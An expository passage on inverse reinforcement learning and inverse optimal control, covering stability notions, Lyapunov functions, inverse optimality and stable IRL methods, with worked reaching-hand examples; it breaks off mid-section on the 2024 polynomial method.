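# Inferring objectives from demonstrations: what stability guarantees assume, and what they mean for learning human values

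## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour, and what could be guaranteed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, from a record of its behaviour. The objective is either a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, which differ only in sign. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) uses the two names as synonyms. Much of the interest in IRL comes from healthcare robotics, partly automated driving and manufacturing, where machines work close to people and need some model of what those people will do.

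An objective inferred from someone's behaviour can help predict what they would do in situations where they haven't been observed. For example, someone who has watched a colleague carry full cups across a kitchen can guess how that colleague would carry a bowl of soup. Engineers would like a guarantee for such guesses, but which guarantee they can have depends on how they want to use the guess and what they assume about the person observed.

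### The parts of the problem

When a person reaches for a cup, the *state* is everything about the arm at a given moment that affects where it can go next, such as the position and velocity of the hand. The *action* is what the person controls from moment to moment, such as the torque the muscles apply at the shoulder and elbow. The *dynamics* are the rule by which state and action produce the next state; for an arm, they are ordinary mechanics. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state, including states the arm would enter only if somebody bumped the elbow. A policy and the dynamics it acts on form a single system called the *closed loop*.

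The *cost* assigns a number to each moment of the reach, adding one penalty for distance from the cup and another for effort or jerkiness. The *value function* gives the least total future cost attainable from each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions, and the *demonstrator* is the person who produced it.

Researchers define these terms differently. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm by four numbers, the angles and angular velocities of the shoulder and elbow. The action is the two joint torques. The cost is a weighted sum of seven candidate terms, including energy use, joint acceleration and the rate at which the torques change, and the weights are the unknowns. The demonstrations come from 15 seated people who pointed at a vertical bar 20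 times from each of five starting postures.

*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart) instead tracks the hand with a depth camera. The state consists of the hand's position, velocity and acceleration along three axes, plus a constant, and the action is a velocity. This makes the dynamics linear and the computation fast. But this description contains no torques, so the method cannot infer an objective about muscular effort.

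### The forward problem and the inverse one

The forward problem runs from objective to behaviour. Write x for the state, u for the action and l(x, u) for the cost of one moment. The optimal policy π* is the one that minimises

l(x₀, u₀) + γ l(x₁, u₁) + γ² l(x₂, u₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later costs. The value function V reduces this long sum to a choice about the next step alone. In each state, the optimal action is the one that minimises l(x, u) + γ V(next state), the cost paid now plus the discounted cost still to come.

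In the inverse problem, the observer has the trajectories but not the cost l, and looks for a cost whose optimal policy best explains what the demonstrator did.

*An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1963) takes an optimal policy and the constraints on the system as given, looks for the criterion functions, or objectives, that lead to that policy, and solves some simple cases. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) gives explicit conditions under which a given linear control law is optimal.

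Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. They characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which is usually large, and derived three algorithms for choosing from it. One of the algorithms needs only a finite number of recorded trajectories. Their two motivations were acquiring a skill from an expert and learning what reward a natural system is optimising.

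### What an inferred objective is for

Ng and Russell gave two reasons for inferring an objective from behaviour. Prediction has since become a separate third purpose, and each of the three requires a different guarantee.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) predicted routes using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces that they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They inferred the drivers' collective preferences for types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. Given the start and end of a trip that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

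When the purpose is forecasting, a wrong objective does no harm as long as the forecasts are right. The observer needs a bound on forecast error in the states the person will actually visit. For a reaching hand, a weaker guarantee is that the predicted hand arrives at the cup. A forecast can meet that guarantee and still predict the wrong path or an arrival that is a second late. These errors matter for a robot that has to yield or assist during the movement, which is the use Mehrdad and colleagues have in mind.

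A machine that is to do the task itself needs a guarantee about results. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one, with highway driving as their example. They suppose that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown. Let μ be the list of discounted totals of each feature that a policy can expect to collect, so that the policy's total reward is w·μ. If the machine's list lies within a distance ε of the expert's, then

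|w·μ(machine) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The machine therefore does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, and nobody has to know what the standard is.

Their algorithm closes the gap in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the machine's policies so far by the widest margin, solves the forward problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops once the margin is below ε. Abbeel and Ng also showed how many demonstrations suffice. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, and an allowed shortfall of 1 where the total reward can be at most 10, about 12,000 are enough for 95% confidence. The expert only has to be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximize the reward. But the guarantee only covers the environment where the expert drove, and it weakens in proportion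 to how much the true reward depends on anything outside the list of features.

Learning what an agent wants is harder than learning to imitate it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this preference elicitation and separate it from imitation because the inferred reward has to match the real one. They count two rewards as close when it would be safe to optimise one in place of the other, and as equivalent when both rank all policies in the same order. An inferred reward can fit the demonstrator's behaviour and still not match the real one. For example, a person could move a full cup slowly because they fear spilling it or because they have a sore shoulder, and both explanations predict the same movement while the cup is full. A robot designed to help needs to know which is true, since someone afraid of spilling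 would like a lid, while someone with a sore shoulder would like the cup carried for them.

### Three meanings of stability

"Stability" has more than one meaning in the guarantees offered in this literature, and a proof of stability in one sense does not establish it in another.

A closed-loop system has *behavioural stability* if, when it starts near its target, it stays near it and converges to it over time. For example, a hand reaching for a cup still gets there after somebody nudges it. Formally, if x* is the target, then for every distance d there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of x* stays within d of it. The distance between the state and x* must also tend to zero over time. Tesfazgi and colleagues use a version for noisy behaviour, in which the state eventually stays within d of x* with a probability as near to 1 as one likes, and converges to x* with probability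 1 from every start in the region considered.

*Inferential stability* means that small errors in the data, or in the observer's assumptions about the demonstrator, cause only small errors in the inferred objective. For example, a barista might guess a regular customer's taste from past orders. If one misheard order is enough to change the guess from "likes strong coffee" to "dislikes coffee", the inference is unstable, however consistent the customer's habits are. Skalse and Abate study this kind of stability when they examine whether a slight mismatch between the assumed and the real demonstrator leads to a proportionally slight error in the reward.

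*Preference stability* means that the objective stays the same over time and that the observer does not alter it. It fails for the customer who used to want tea, took coffee because the barista recommended it, and has wanted coffee ever since. Most work on IRL assumes preference stability. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to twelve weeks of driving at all hours, and Skalse and Abate assume that a single true reward underlies the data.

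Only behavioural stability has a standard method of proof, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s. A *Lyapunov function* W assigns a number to each state, is lowest at the target, and falls along every trajectory. The height of a marble sinking through a bowl of honey behaves like this. For a system that moves in steps the conditions are

W(x) > W(x*) for every x other than x*

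W(xₜ₊₁) − W(xₜ) < 0 whenever xₜ is not x*

and in continuous time dW/dt < 0 replaces the second line. The attraction of the method is that nobody has to solve for the motion; it is enough to check a condition at each state.

If the behaviour is random, W only has to fall on average. Tesfazgi and colleagues also show that the condition on the minimum holds automatically when W is continuous and the system stays in a closed, bounded region. W must then have a lowest point in that region. If that point were not the target, W would have to fall further at the next step, which is impossible.

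### A worked example

One small system is enough to show the forward problem solved from start to finish. Let x be the distance of the hand from the cup along a line, and let

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the person's correction and a sets what happens without one. If a is positive, errors grow when left alone, as they do for someone balancing a broom. The cost is the integral over all future time of qx² + u², with q positive. A large q means that distance from the cup matters a great deal compared with effort. There is no discounting.

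Guess that the value function has the form V(x) = px², for some number p still to find. As the hand moves, V changes at the rate 2px(ax + u). Under the optimal action, the cost paid at each instant exactly equals the fall in the cost still to come; under any other action it is greater. Hence

0 = minimum over u of [qx² + u² + 2px(ax + u)]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2px = 0, so u = −px. The optimal policy is therefore u = −kx with k = p. Putting this back into the equation leaves

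k² − 2ak − q = 0

which has the solutions k = a ± √(a² + q). The total cost kx² cannot be negative, so the plus sign is the right one:

k = a + √(a² + q)

For a = 1 and q = 3, this gives k = 3. The closed loop is dx/dt = x − 3x = −2x, so a hand that starts 10 cm from the cup is 1.4 cm from it after one second. The function W(x) = x² proves behavioural stability, since dW/dt = 2x(−2x) = −4x², which is negative everywhere except at the cup. The rejected solution, k = −1, would give dx/dt = 2x, and the hand would be 74 cm from the cup after one second.

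When the state has many dimensions, k becomes a matrix and its quadratic equation becomes the algebraic Riccati equation, which Chen presents in lecture slides on linear systems.

For any action u, the bracket above equals (u + kx)². This is the extra cost per unit of time of taking u instead of the optimal action, assuming the person acts optimally afterwards.

### Models of the demonstrator

To run this backwards, from actions to q, the observer needs a *demonstrator model*, an assumed link from objective to behaviour.

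The simplest model is exact optimality, in which the demonstrator always takes the best action. In the example, every recorded action would equal exactly −3x, and a single departure would refute the model. Mehrdad and colleagues say that people are not strictly optimal, and they use optimal control to describe compactly the regularities in how people move.

A common fix is to assume that people act optimally apart from random noise. Tesfazgi and colleagues model the action as π*(x) plus a random disturbance with an average of zero, which represents things like the imprecision of muscles. The size of the disturbance may depend on the state, but they require it to shrink to zero at the target, so a person reaching for a cup becomes more precise as the hand gets closer.

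Boltzmann rationality assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the greatest total reward the person can get by starting with that action. The parameter β, which Skalse and Abate call the temperature, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose reaching for the far one of two cups gives one unit less reward than reaching for the near one. With β = 0, the person picks at random. With β = 1, they pick the near cup 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time.

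Ziebart and colleagues apply the same exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions, which can give different probabilities. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

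In the worked example, Boltzmann rationality is a case of optimality plus noise. The extra cost of an action is (u + 3x)² per unit of time, so over a short step the exponential rule gives a bell curve centred on the optimal action, −3x. The curve has the same width at every x, including x = 0, so a hand that follows this model keeps trembling near the cup and never converges to it. This is why Tesfazgi and colleagues have to assume that the noise vanishes at the target before they can prove anything about convergence.

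## Are optimal behaviour and stable behaviour the same thing?

A person reaching for a cup can always take the best action under their objective and still move steadily away from the cup, if that objective gives little weight to the future. Conversely, they can reach the cup every time with a policy that isn't optimal for any objective the observer considered. An observer therefore can't assume that an inferred objective will predict stable behaviour, or that stable behaviour comes from one of the objectives they considered.

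### Optimal behaviour can be unstable

Without discounting, optimal behaviour is usually stable. Suppose the cost is *meaningful*, that is, positive everywhere except at the target. At every step of an optimal trajectory, the value function V then falls by exactly the cost of that step, so it keeps falling until the state reaches the target. This makes V a Lyapunov function, provided V is finite and continuous and the cost does not approach zero far from the target.

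Discounting breaks the argument. With a discount factor γ below 1, V(xₜ) equals l(xₜ, uₜ) + γV(xₜ₊₁), and a little rearranging shows that V falls only when

l(xₜ, uₜ) > (1 − γ) V(xₜ)

For V to fall, the current cost must be more than a fraction 1 − γ of the total discounted cost. If most of the cost lies in the future, V can rise, and the proof of stability fails.

Behaviour can then become unstable too. Take a system in which the distance from the target doubles at every step unless somebody corrects it,

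xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ

with the cost x² + u². Guess that V(x) = px². The optimal action minimises x² + u² + γp(2x + u)², which gives u = −2γpx/(1 + γp) and hence

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ/(1 + γp)

The state converges only if γp is greater than 1. Putting the optimal action back into the equation for V leaves

γp² + (1 − 5γ)p − 1 = 0

and the positive solution has γp above 1 exactly when γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the distance shrinks to 42% of its size at each step. With γ = 0.2, it grows by a factor of about 1.38 at each step, forever. The person is not making a mistake. Correcting hard is expensive today, and each later step counts for only a fifth as much as the one before it. The squared distance grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, which is less than 5, so even the endless total of discounted costs is finite.

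*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition that rules this out. It requires V(x) to be at most C times the lowest cost that any action could incur in state x, for some C below 1/(1 − γ). In the example, the lowest cost is x², from doing nothing, so the condition holds only when γ > 3/4. It misses the stable cases between 1/3 and 3/4, mostly because it ignores the effort that the optimal policy uses. Replacing the lowest possible cost with the cost of the optimal action makes the condition exact in this example.

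In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, even the improved condition leaves a gap. The original condition holds for γ above about 0.846 and the improved one for γ above about 0.334, but the optimal closed loop is stable for γ above about 0.312. For γ between about 0.312 and 0.334, V rises at some states although the system converges. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap for linear systems with quadratic costs by proving that the optimal policy is stable if and only if γV plus some quadratic function is a Lyapunov function.

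One of their examples also shows that less discounting doesn't always mean more stability. The system is two-dimensional and settles if left alone. At γ = 0, the optimal policy does nothing, so the system settles. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal actions drive it away from the target, and above 0.12 it is stable again.

The reaching hand of the worked example has a similar threshold. If the cost at time t carries the weight e^(−ρt), then along an optimal path V changes at the rate ρV − l, as Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, show. With a = 1 and q = 3, the optimal gain becomes

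k = (1 − ρ/2) + √((1 − ρ/2)² + 3)

and the hand converges only if ρ is below 4. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) contains the general result for linear systems with quadratic costs. At most one solution of the equation for V gives a stable closed loop, and if the discounting is too fast, none does.

For nonlinear systems, the guarantees are weaker. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, assume that some sequence of actions can bring the state to the target at a reasonable cost, and that the cost can't stay low while the state stays away from the target. The second assumption, called detectability, allows a cost that ignores the hand's velocity, since a hand can't stay at the cup while moving. They then prove *practical* stability: for any bounded region of starting states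 and any small neighbourhood of the target, if γ is close enough to 1, optimal behaviour brings the state into the neighbourhood and keeps it there. Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs*, extend this work to costs that change over time in ways other than discounting. If the dynamics are random, the state may not stay in the neighbourhood. For that case, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood.

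Leaving distance out of the cost can also lead to instability. If the doubling system has the cost u² alone, the best policy is to do nothing, at any discount factor. But Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues show that a constraint can replace the missing penalty. If the state has to stay between −1 and 1, doing nothing is no longer allowed, and for γ above 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies the distance by 1/(2γ) at each step, which brings it to zero. Similarly, somebody who stays in the middle of a narrow bridge may be doing so only because they need to avoid the edges.

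### Stable behaviour can fail to be optimal

In 1964, Kalman asked whether every stabilising linear policy is optimal for some meaningful cost. The answer was no, as Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024) recount in their history of *inverse optimality*. A policy is inverse optimal if it is optimal for some meaningful cost that one finds after finding the policy.

Kalman's test for a policy with a single action u uses the *return difference*. To find it, we cut the link between the policy and the dynamics and feed a sine wave of frequency ω into the dynamics in place of the action. The state responds, and the policy computes the action it would have taken. The return difference is the input wave minus this computed action, divided by the input wave. Kalman showed that a stable linear policy is optimal for a cost that adds u² to a quadratic function of the state exactly when the return difference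 has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency.

For the reaching hand, with dx/dt = ax + u and u = −kx, the square of that size is

(ω² + (k − a)²)/(ω² + a²)

which is at least 1 when (k − a)² ≥ a². If a = 1, every k above 1 brings the hand to the cup, but only k of 2 or more passes the test. The equation from the worked example gives the same answer, because q = k² − 2k is negative for any k between 1 and 2. At k = 1.5, q would have to be −0.75, so the person would be enjoying the distance from the cup while walking the hand towards it.

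In the boundary case, k = 2, q is 0 and the cost depends only on effort. Doing nothing would have a lower cost, so k = 2 is optimal only among policies that reach the cup. A cost of this form is meaningful only if k is above 2.

In effect, the threshold gives these optimal policies a reserve. Anyone with k above 2 could halve every correction and still reach the cup, but someone with k = 1.5 who did the same would lose control of the hand. Karafyllis and colleagues prove that their optimal policies for moving a tank of liquid have such a reserve, and describe it as typical of inverse optimality.

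A different price for effort in different states doesn't rescue k = 1.5. To see why, write the equation from the worked example for a general cost. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation,

0 = minimum over u of [l(x, u) + V′(x)(x + u)]

where V′ is the slope of V. Let the cost be q(x) + r(x)u², with any positive r(x). The minimum lies at u = −V′/(2r), so the policy u = −1.5x requires V′ = 3r(x)x. Putting this back gives q(x) = −0.75r(x)x², which is negative everywhere except at the cup.

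But the same policy is optimal for the integral of

1.6875x⁴ + u⁴

To check this, try V(x) = 3.375x⁴, whose slope is 13.5x³. The bracket in the HJB equation is 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴ + 13.5x³(x + u). Its derivative with respect to u is zero when 4u³ = −13.5x³, so u = −1.5x, and this is the minimum because the bracket is convex in u. The bracket then equals

1.6875x⁴ + 5.0625x⁴ + 13.5x³(−0.5x) = 0

as required. The fourth power makes a hard correction very expensive compared with a gentle one, which suits a person who corrects gently for longer. If effort costs |u|ᵖ, the same calculation shows that k has to be at least p/(p − 1), which is 2 for squared effort, 4/3 for the fourth power and 1.2 for the sixth. Every k above 1 is therefore optimal for some power.

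There is even a quadratic cost that works, namely x²/4 + (x + u)². Since x + u is the velocity of the hand, this cost penalises speed instead of effort, and the best velocity is −x/2, which is what k = 1.5 produces. Whether a stable policy counts as optimal therefore depends on which costs the observer is willing to consider. If any cost is allowed, the question becomes empty. Take any stabilising policy π with a Lyapunov function W, and let the cost be

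−dW/dt + R(x)(u − π(x))²

For a large enough R(x), this cost is positive away from the target, and π is optimal for it. But the cost contains π, so the observer learns nothing new from it.

The costs an observer considers affect the accuracy of its predictions. Suppose a person has k = 1.5 and the observer looks for a cost of the form qx² + u² with q positive. The closest k that such a cost can produce is just above 2. If the hand starts 10 cm from the cup, the model predicts that it will be 3.7 cm away after one second, when it is actually still 6.1 cm away. The model correctly predicts that the hand will reach the cup, but its timing is badly wrong.

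Allowing a wider class of costs can make more of them consistent with the same behaviour. For example, k = 3 is optimal for both 3x² + u² and 135x⁴ + u⁴, so no amount of noiseless data from this system could distinguish a person with one objective from a person with the other. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to lead to the same optimal policy.

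### Is every control Lyapunov function a value function?

Moylan and Anderson (1973) took Kalman's question to nonlinear systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f and g can be curved functions of the state but the action enters linearly. Frequencies are of little use here, but a similar test is available. Let the policy be u = −k(x), and suppose it is optimal for q(x) + u². As in the worked example, any other action costs an extra (u + k(x))² per unit of time. Start the system at its target and apply any actions at all. Adding up the costs gives

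∫(u + k(x))² dt = ∫(q(x) + u²) dt + V(final state) ≥ ∫u² dt

A policy that breaks this inequality for some sequence of actions can't be optimal for such a cost.

Later work starts from a function instead of a policy. Take a smooth function V that is lowest at the target and grows without limit away from it. Along any trajectory it changes at the rate

dV/dt = A(x) + B(x)u

where A is the part due to f and B the part that the action controls. V is a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) if, in every state except the target, some action makes it fall. Wherever B is not zero, a strong enough action in the right direction will do. So the only thing to check is that A is negative wherever B is zero. Artstein (1983) proved that a system has a CLF exactly when some policy stabilises it and is continuous everywhere except possibly at the target.

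Sontag (1989) gave an explicit policy, which Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, take as their starting point:

u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B where B is not zero, and u = 0 where it is

Substituting this into dV/dt gives −√(A² + B⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. For the reaching hand with V = x², A is 2x² and B is 2x, so the formula gives k = 1 + √5, or about 3.24. This policy is optimal for the cost 4x² + u². Halving Sontag's action gives k of about 1.62, which still stabilises the hand but is not optimal for any meaningful cost with squared effort, because k is below 2.

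Freeman and Kokotović (1996) proposed using the smallest action that makes V fall at a chosen rate. They also proved that, for systems with disturbances, every CLF of a suitably robust kind is the value function of a meaningful problem. *On The Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization*, a 2026 paper on designing optimisation algorithms, states the link as "a control Lyapunov function is a meaningful value function".

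Without disturbances, the proof is short. Let the cost be q(x) + r(x)u² and choose

q(x) = −A(x) + B(x)²/(4r(x))

With this choice, V satisfies the HJB equation automatically, but we still need q to be positive. Where B is zero, q is already positive because A is negative. Elsewhere, a small enough r(x) makes q positive. *Locally optimal controllers and globally inverse optimal controllers* (Benachour, Stein Shiromoto and Andrieu, 2018) reduces the weight on effort as V grows, and shows that a single continuous r(x) can work everywhere. If V has the right shape near the target, the cost there also matches a quadratic cost chosen in advance.

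The optimal policy for the new cost function is u = −B/(2r). The CLF determines the direction of the action in every state, and the weight r on effort determines its size. For the hand, V = x² gives k = 1/r, and q is positive only if r is below 1/2, so k must be above 2. The function x² also proves that k = 1.5 is stable, since it decreases along that policy's trajectories. But if the cost function squares effort, x² is the value function only for policies with k above 2, which excludes k = 1.5.

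Combining this result with the *converse Lyapunov theorems*, which infer a Lyapunov function from stability, does not show that every stabilising policy is optimal. Benachour and colleagues use a converse theorem that Jaroslav Kurzweil proved in the 1950s. Under this theorem, if a continuous policy gives behavioural stability from every starting state, a smooth Lyapunov function for that policy exists. That function is also a CLF, because the policy itself supplies an action that makes it decrease. By the earlier result, it is therefore the value function of some meaningful cost. But the optimal policy for that cost can differ from the original policy.

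A CLF also does not determine a single cost. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (Jouini and Rantzer, 2021) fixes the CLF and adjusts the costs of state and effort together, so that the value function stays the same while the policy becomes more or less aggressive. For the system dx/dt = −sin x + u with effort cost Ru², a state cost of x² leads to an HJB equation that is hard to solve, whereas a state cost of (1 + 1/(4R)) sin²x immediately gives V = 1 − cos x and u = −sin(x)/(2R). This freedom is convenient for an engineer, but it means that an observer who learns a CLF from demonstrations can use it to predict where someone will end up without learning how they trade effort against speed.

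### Families of inverse-optimal policies

The Curtis–Beard construction, which Krstić and Bhan describe as too little known, captures all the inverse-optimal policies that belong to one CLF. With a single action, each has the form u = −πB, where

π ≥ (A + √(A² + ρB²))/B²

and ρ is a positive function of the state that the designer chooses. For the hand with V = x², this gives k ≥ 1 + √(1 + ρ/x²), which is always above 2. The construction is complete but hard to use, since the designer has to pick two functions of the whole state, ρ and π, whose effect on the movement is difficult to foresee.

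Krstić and Bhan let the designer choose only the cost of effort, a convex function c(|u|). They start from Freeman and Kokotović's smallest action and enlarge it by an amount that depends on c. To find that amount, they form the function

Θ(s) = s − c(s)/c′(s)

and invert it. If c is the power sᵖ, inverting Θ multiplies the action by p/(p − 1), which doubles it for squared effort and adds a third for the fourth power. The enlarged policy is then optimal for a cost r(x)c(|u|) on effort plus a positive cost on the state, both of which the method supplies.

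The case k = 1.5 fits this recipe. If V = 3.375x⁴ must fall at the rate 1.6875x⁴, the smallest action that achieves this has k = 1.125, and multiplying it by 4/3 gives 1.5. With squared effort, the multiplier is 2, which gives k = 2.25. An observer who knew how a person's dislike of effort grows could therefore tell which stable policies that person might find optimal. Krstić and Bhan also show that a neural network can approximate the mapping from c to the multiplier closely enough to keep practical stability.

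Some systems only allow positive actions, so a cost that treats positive and negative actions alike makes no sense. Krstic (2026), in *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control*, considers prey X and predators Y, where people can remove predators but not add them, in units that make the target X = Y = 1. Removing predators at the rate Y²/X stabilises the populations. Krstic then exaggerates this rule, for example to Y³/X², which removes more than the original rule when predators outnumber prey and less when prey outnumber predators. Rules from this family are optimal for costs that treat overharvesting and underharvesting differently, with the original CLF as the value function.

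Other systems have no threshold like the one that excluded k = 1.5. If nothing moves without an action, A is zero everywhere. For dx/dt = u, for example, every positive k is optimal for the cost k²x² + u². *Inverse Optimal Feedback Stabilization of 3D Nonholonomic Vehicles in Spherical Coordinates* (2026) and *Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* (2026) derive families of optimal policies for systems of this type, in this case vehicles that move in three dimensions but can't slide sideways. In the second paper, the policies are optimal only among controls that bring the vehicle to its target, so the cost explains how the vehicle approaches the target, but the paper assumes that it goes there.

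## How can an objective be learned so that the predicted behaviour is sure to be stable?

An observer can infer a cost that fits every recorded movement but whose optimal policy never reaches the cup. Most IRL methods have no safeguard against this. Many are also slow, because they solve the forward problem again for each candidate cost. *Dynamic movement primitives*, a faster technique from robotics, guarantee stability by fitting a stable differential equation directly to the recorded movement. But that equation describes the person and the arm together, with no separate policy, so an observer can't use it to predict how the person would move with a heavier cup.

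In 2021, Tesfazgi and colleagues designed a method for systems that move in discrete steps, intended to combine the advantages of both approaches. *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024) extended it to continuous time. Both versions search for a control Lyapunov function (CLF) instead of a cost function.

### Searching for a CLF

The method uses a fixed formula to turn a candidate function V into a policy, then compares the steps this policy would take with the steps the person took. It allows only candidates whose value decreases along every trajectory of their own policy, and from these it picks the one whose policy best matches the person's steps.

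For dynamics of the form xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ, the 2021 formula is

u = −β g(x) V′(f(x))

where β is a fixed positive number. Here f(x) is the state that would come next if the person did nothing, and V′(f(x)) is the slope of V at that point. The action pushes the state downhill from there.

Suppose V(x) = cx² for the system whose distance x from the target doubles at every step unless somebody corrects it. The slope of V at 2x is 4cx, so with β = 0.2, the value in the 2021 experiments, the action is −0.8cx and the next state is (2 − 0.8c)x. V falls if 2 − 0.8c is between −1 and 1, which means c must be between 1.25 and 3.75. If the recorded distances are 10, 4.2 and 1.8 cm, the best c is about 1.97, which shrinks the distance at each step to 42% of its previous value.

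The score of a candidate comes from the assumption that people act optimally apart from random noise. With a single state variable, it is

log P(V) − Σ (xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ) − g(xₜ)û(xₜ))² / s(xₜ)²

where û is the candidate's policy, s(xₜ) is the standard deviation that the noise adds to the next state, and P(V) is a prior probability that favours simple functions. Errors near the target count for more, because the person is less noisy there. The score contains no recorded actions. An observer who knows f and g needs to record only the states.

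An exact score would use the optimal policy, which usually has no closed form. By using û instead, the observer avoids solving a forward problem for every candidate, but V may match the person's own value function less closely. Suppose the person in the example minimises x² + u² with a discount factor of 0.9. Their value function is then about 4.16x², whereas the method finds 1.97x². The method still predicts the movement correctly, but the scale of V depends on the choice of β.

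The policy û has a simple formula but can reproduce a great variety of behaviour. Tesfazgi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator makes no random errors and f never sends two different states to the same place, some V reproduces every recorded step exactly. The proof is short when the actions can push the state in every direction, because each recorded step then determines the slope of V at one point, and there is always a function with given slopes at finitely many separate points. But the proof doesn't show that this V also falls along every trajectory, and V is almost unconstrained between the recorded points.

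### What the proofs assume

Both papers assume that the observer knows the dynamics f and g. The observer needs them to predict the next state under a candidate's policy and to check that V falls. The 2024 paper also assumes that the size of the noise is known, because the score depends on it. Assuming known dynamics is reasonable when the person is moving a robot arm that engineers have already measured, but it is harder to justify for an unaided human arm.

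The task must have a single target state, which is the only state where V doesn't have to fall. Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that many complex tasks meet this requirement, because people can carry them out as a sequence of movements with one target each.

The noise must vanish at the target, or the hand would keep trembling there. In the 2021 proof, this assumption allows the expected value of V to stay at 0 once the hand reaches the target. If the noise still had a standard deviation of σ there and V were cx², the expected value of V one step later would be at least cσ².

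Finally, the demonstrator's noisy policy must stabilise the system. The converse Lyapunov theorems then guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists, so the constraints have at least one solution. The constraints make the learned policy stable in the model, and would do so even if the demonstrator were unstable.

Both papers add that searching only among CLFs is not a limitation, because every CLF is the value function of some meaningful cost. But the optimal policy for that cost can differ from the demonstrator's policy.

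The 2021 version has a further difficulty because its demonstrator discounts later costs. A discounted value function can rise even when the optimal policy is stable, so the constraint may exclude the demonstrator's own value function, even though other functions satisfy it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by adding a neural network correction to the value function and letting the sum rise at some steps.

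### The 2021 version: a grid and a margin

The 2021 version represents V using a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two states are. With common kernels, V is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each recorded state and each point of a grid. A reaching task with 44 recorded states and 100 grid points therefore has 144 weights to find. Such a sum can approximate any continuous function, and the prior penalises weights that would make V more irregular than the data require.

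V has to fall at infinitely many states, but a computer can only check finitely many. The solution is to check the grid and leave a margin. Let ΔV(x) be the expected change in V over one step from x, and let L be its *Lipschitz constant*, which means that ΔV differs by at most L times the distance between any two states. Let ξ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constraint is

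ΔV < −Lξ

at every grid point except the target, where ΔV must not be positive. (This takes the target to be a grid point and V to be lowest there.) Any state more than ξ from the target has another grid point within ξ, so its own ΔV is less than −Lξ + Lξ = 0.

V therefore falls on average everywhere outside a ball of radius ξ around the target. The state reaches this ball, but V may rise inside it, so the state can leave temporarily. The result also depends on the paper's assumption that the state never leaves the bounded region covered by the grid. No constraint on V enforces this for the learned policy.

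A finer grid gives a smaller ball but takes more computation. With ten points per axis, two state variables need 100 grid points and four need 10,000. Tesfazgi and colleagues suggest making the grid finer only where the data or the dynamics require it, and using local Lipschitz constants.

The margin is also hard to satisfy close to the target. On an even grid with spacing h and n state variables, ξ is h√n/2. At a point next to the target, V can fall by at most Lh, because ΔV is zero at the target. The constraint therefore has no solution with four or more state variables, because √n/2 is then at least 1. This would rule out the four-variable arm in the experiments by Mehrdad and colleagues. Exempting a larger ball around the target from the check would make the constraint satisfiable but weaken the guarantee.

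### The 2024 version: polynomials

In continuous time, V changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)u, the sum of a part due to the dynamics and a part due to the action. The 2024 formula for the policy is

u = −λ(x)B(x)

so that

dV/dt = A − λB²

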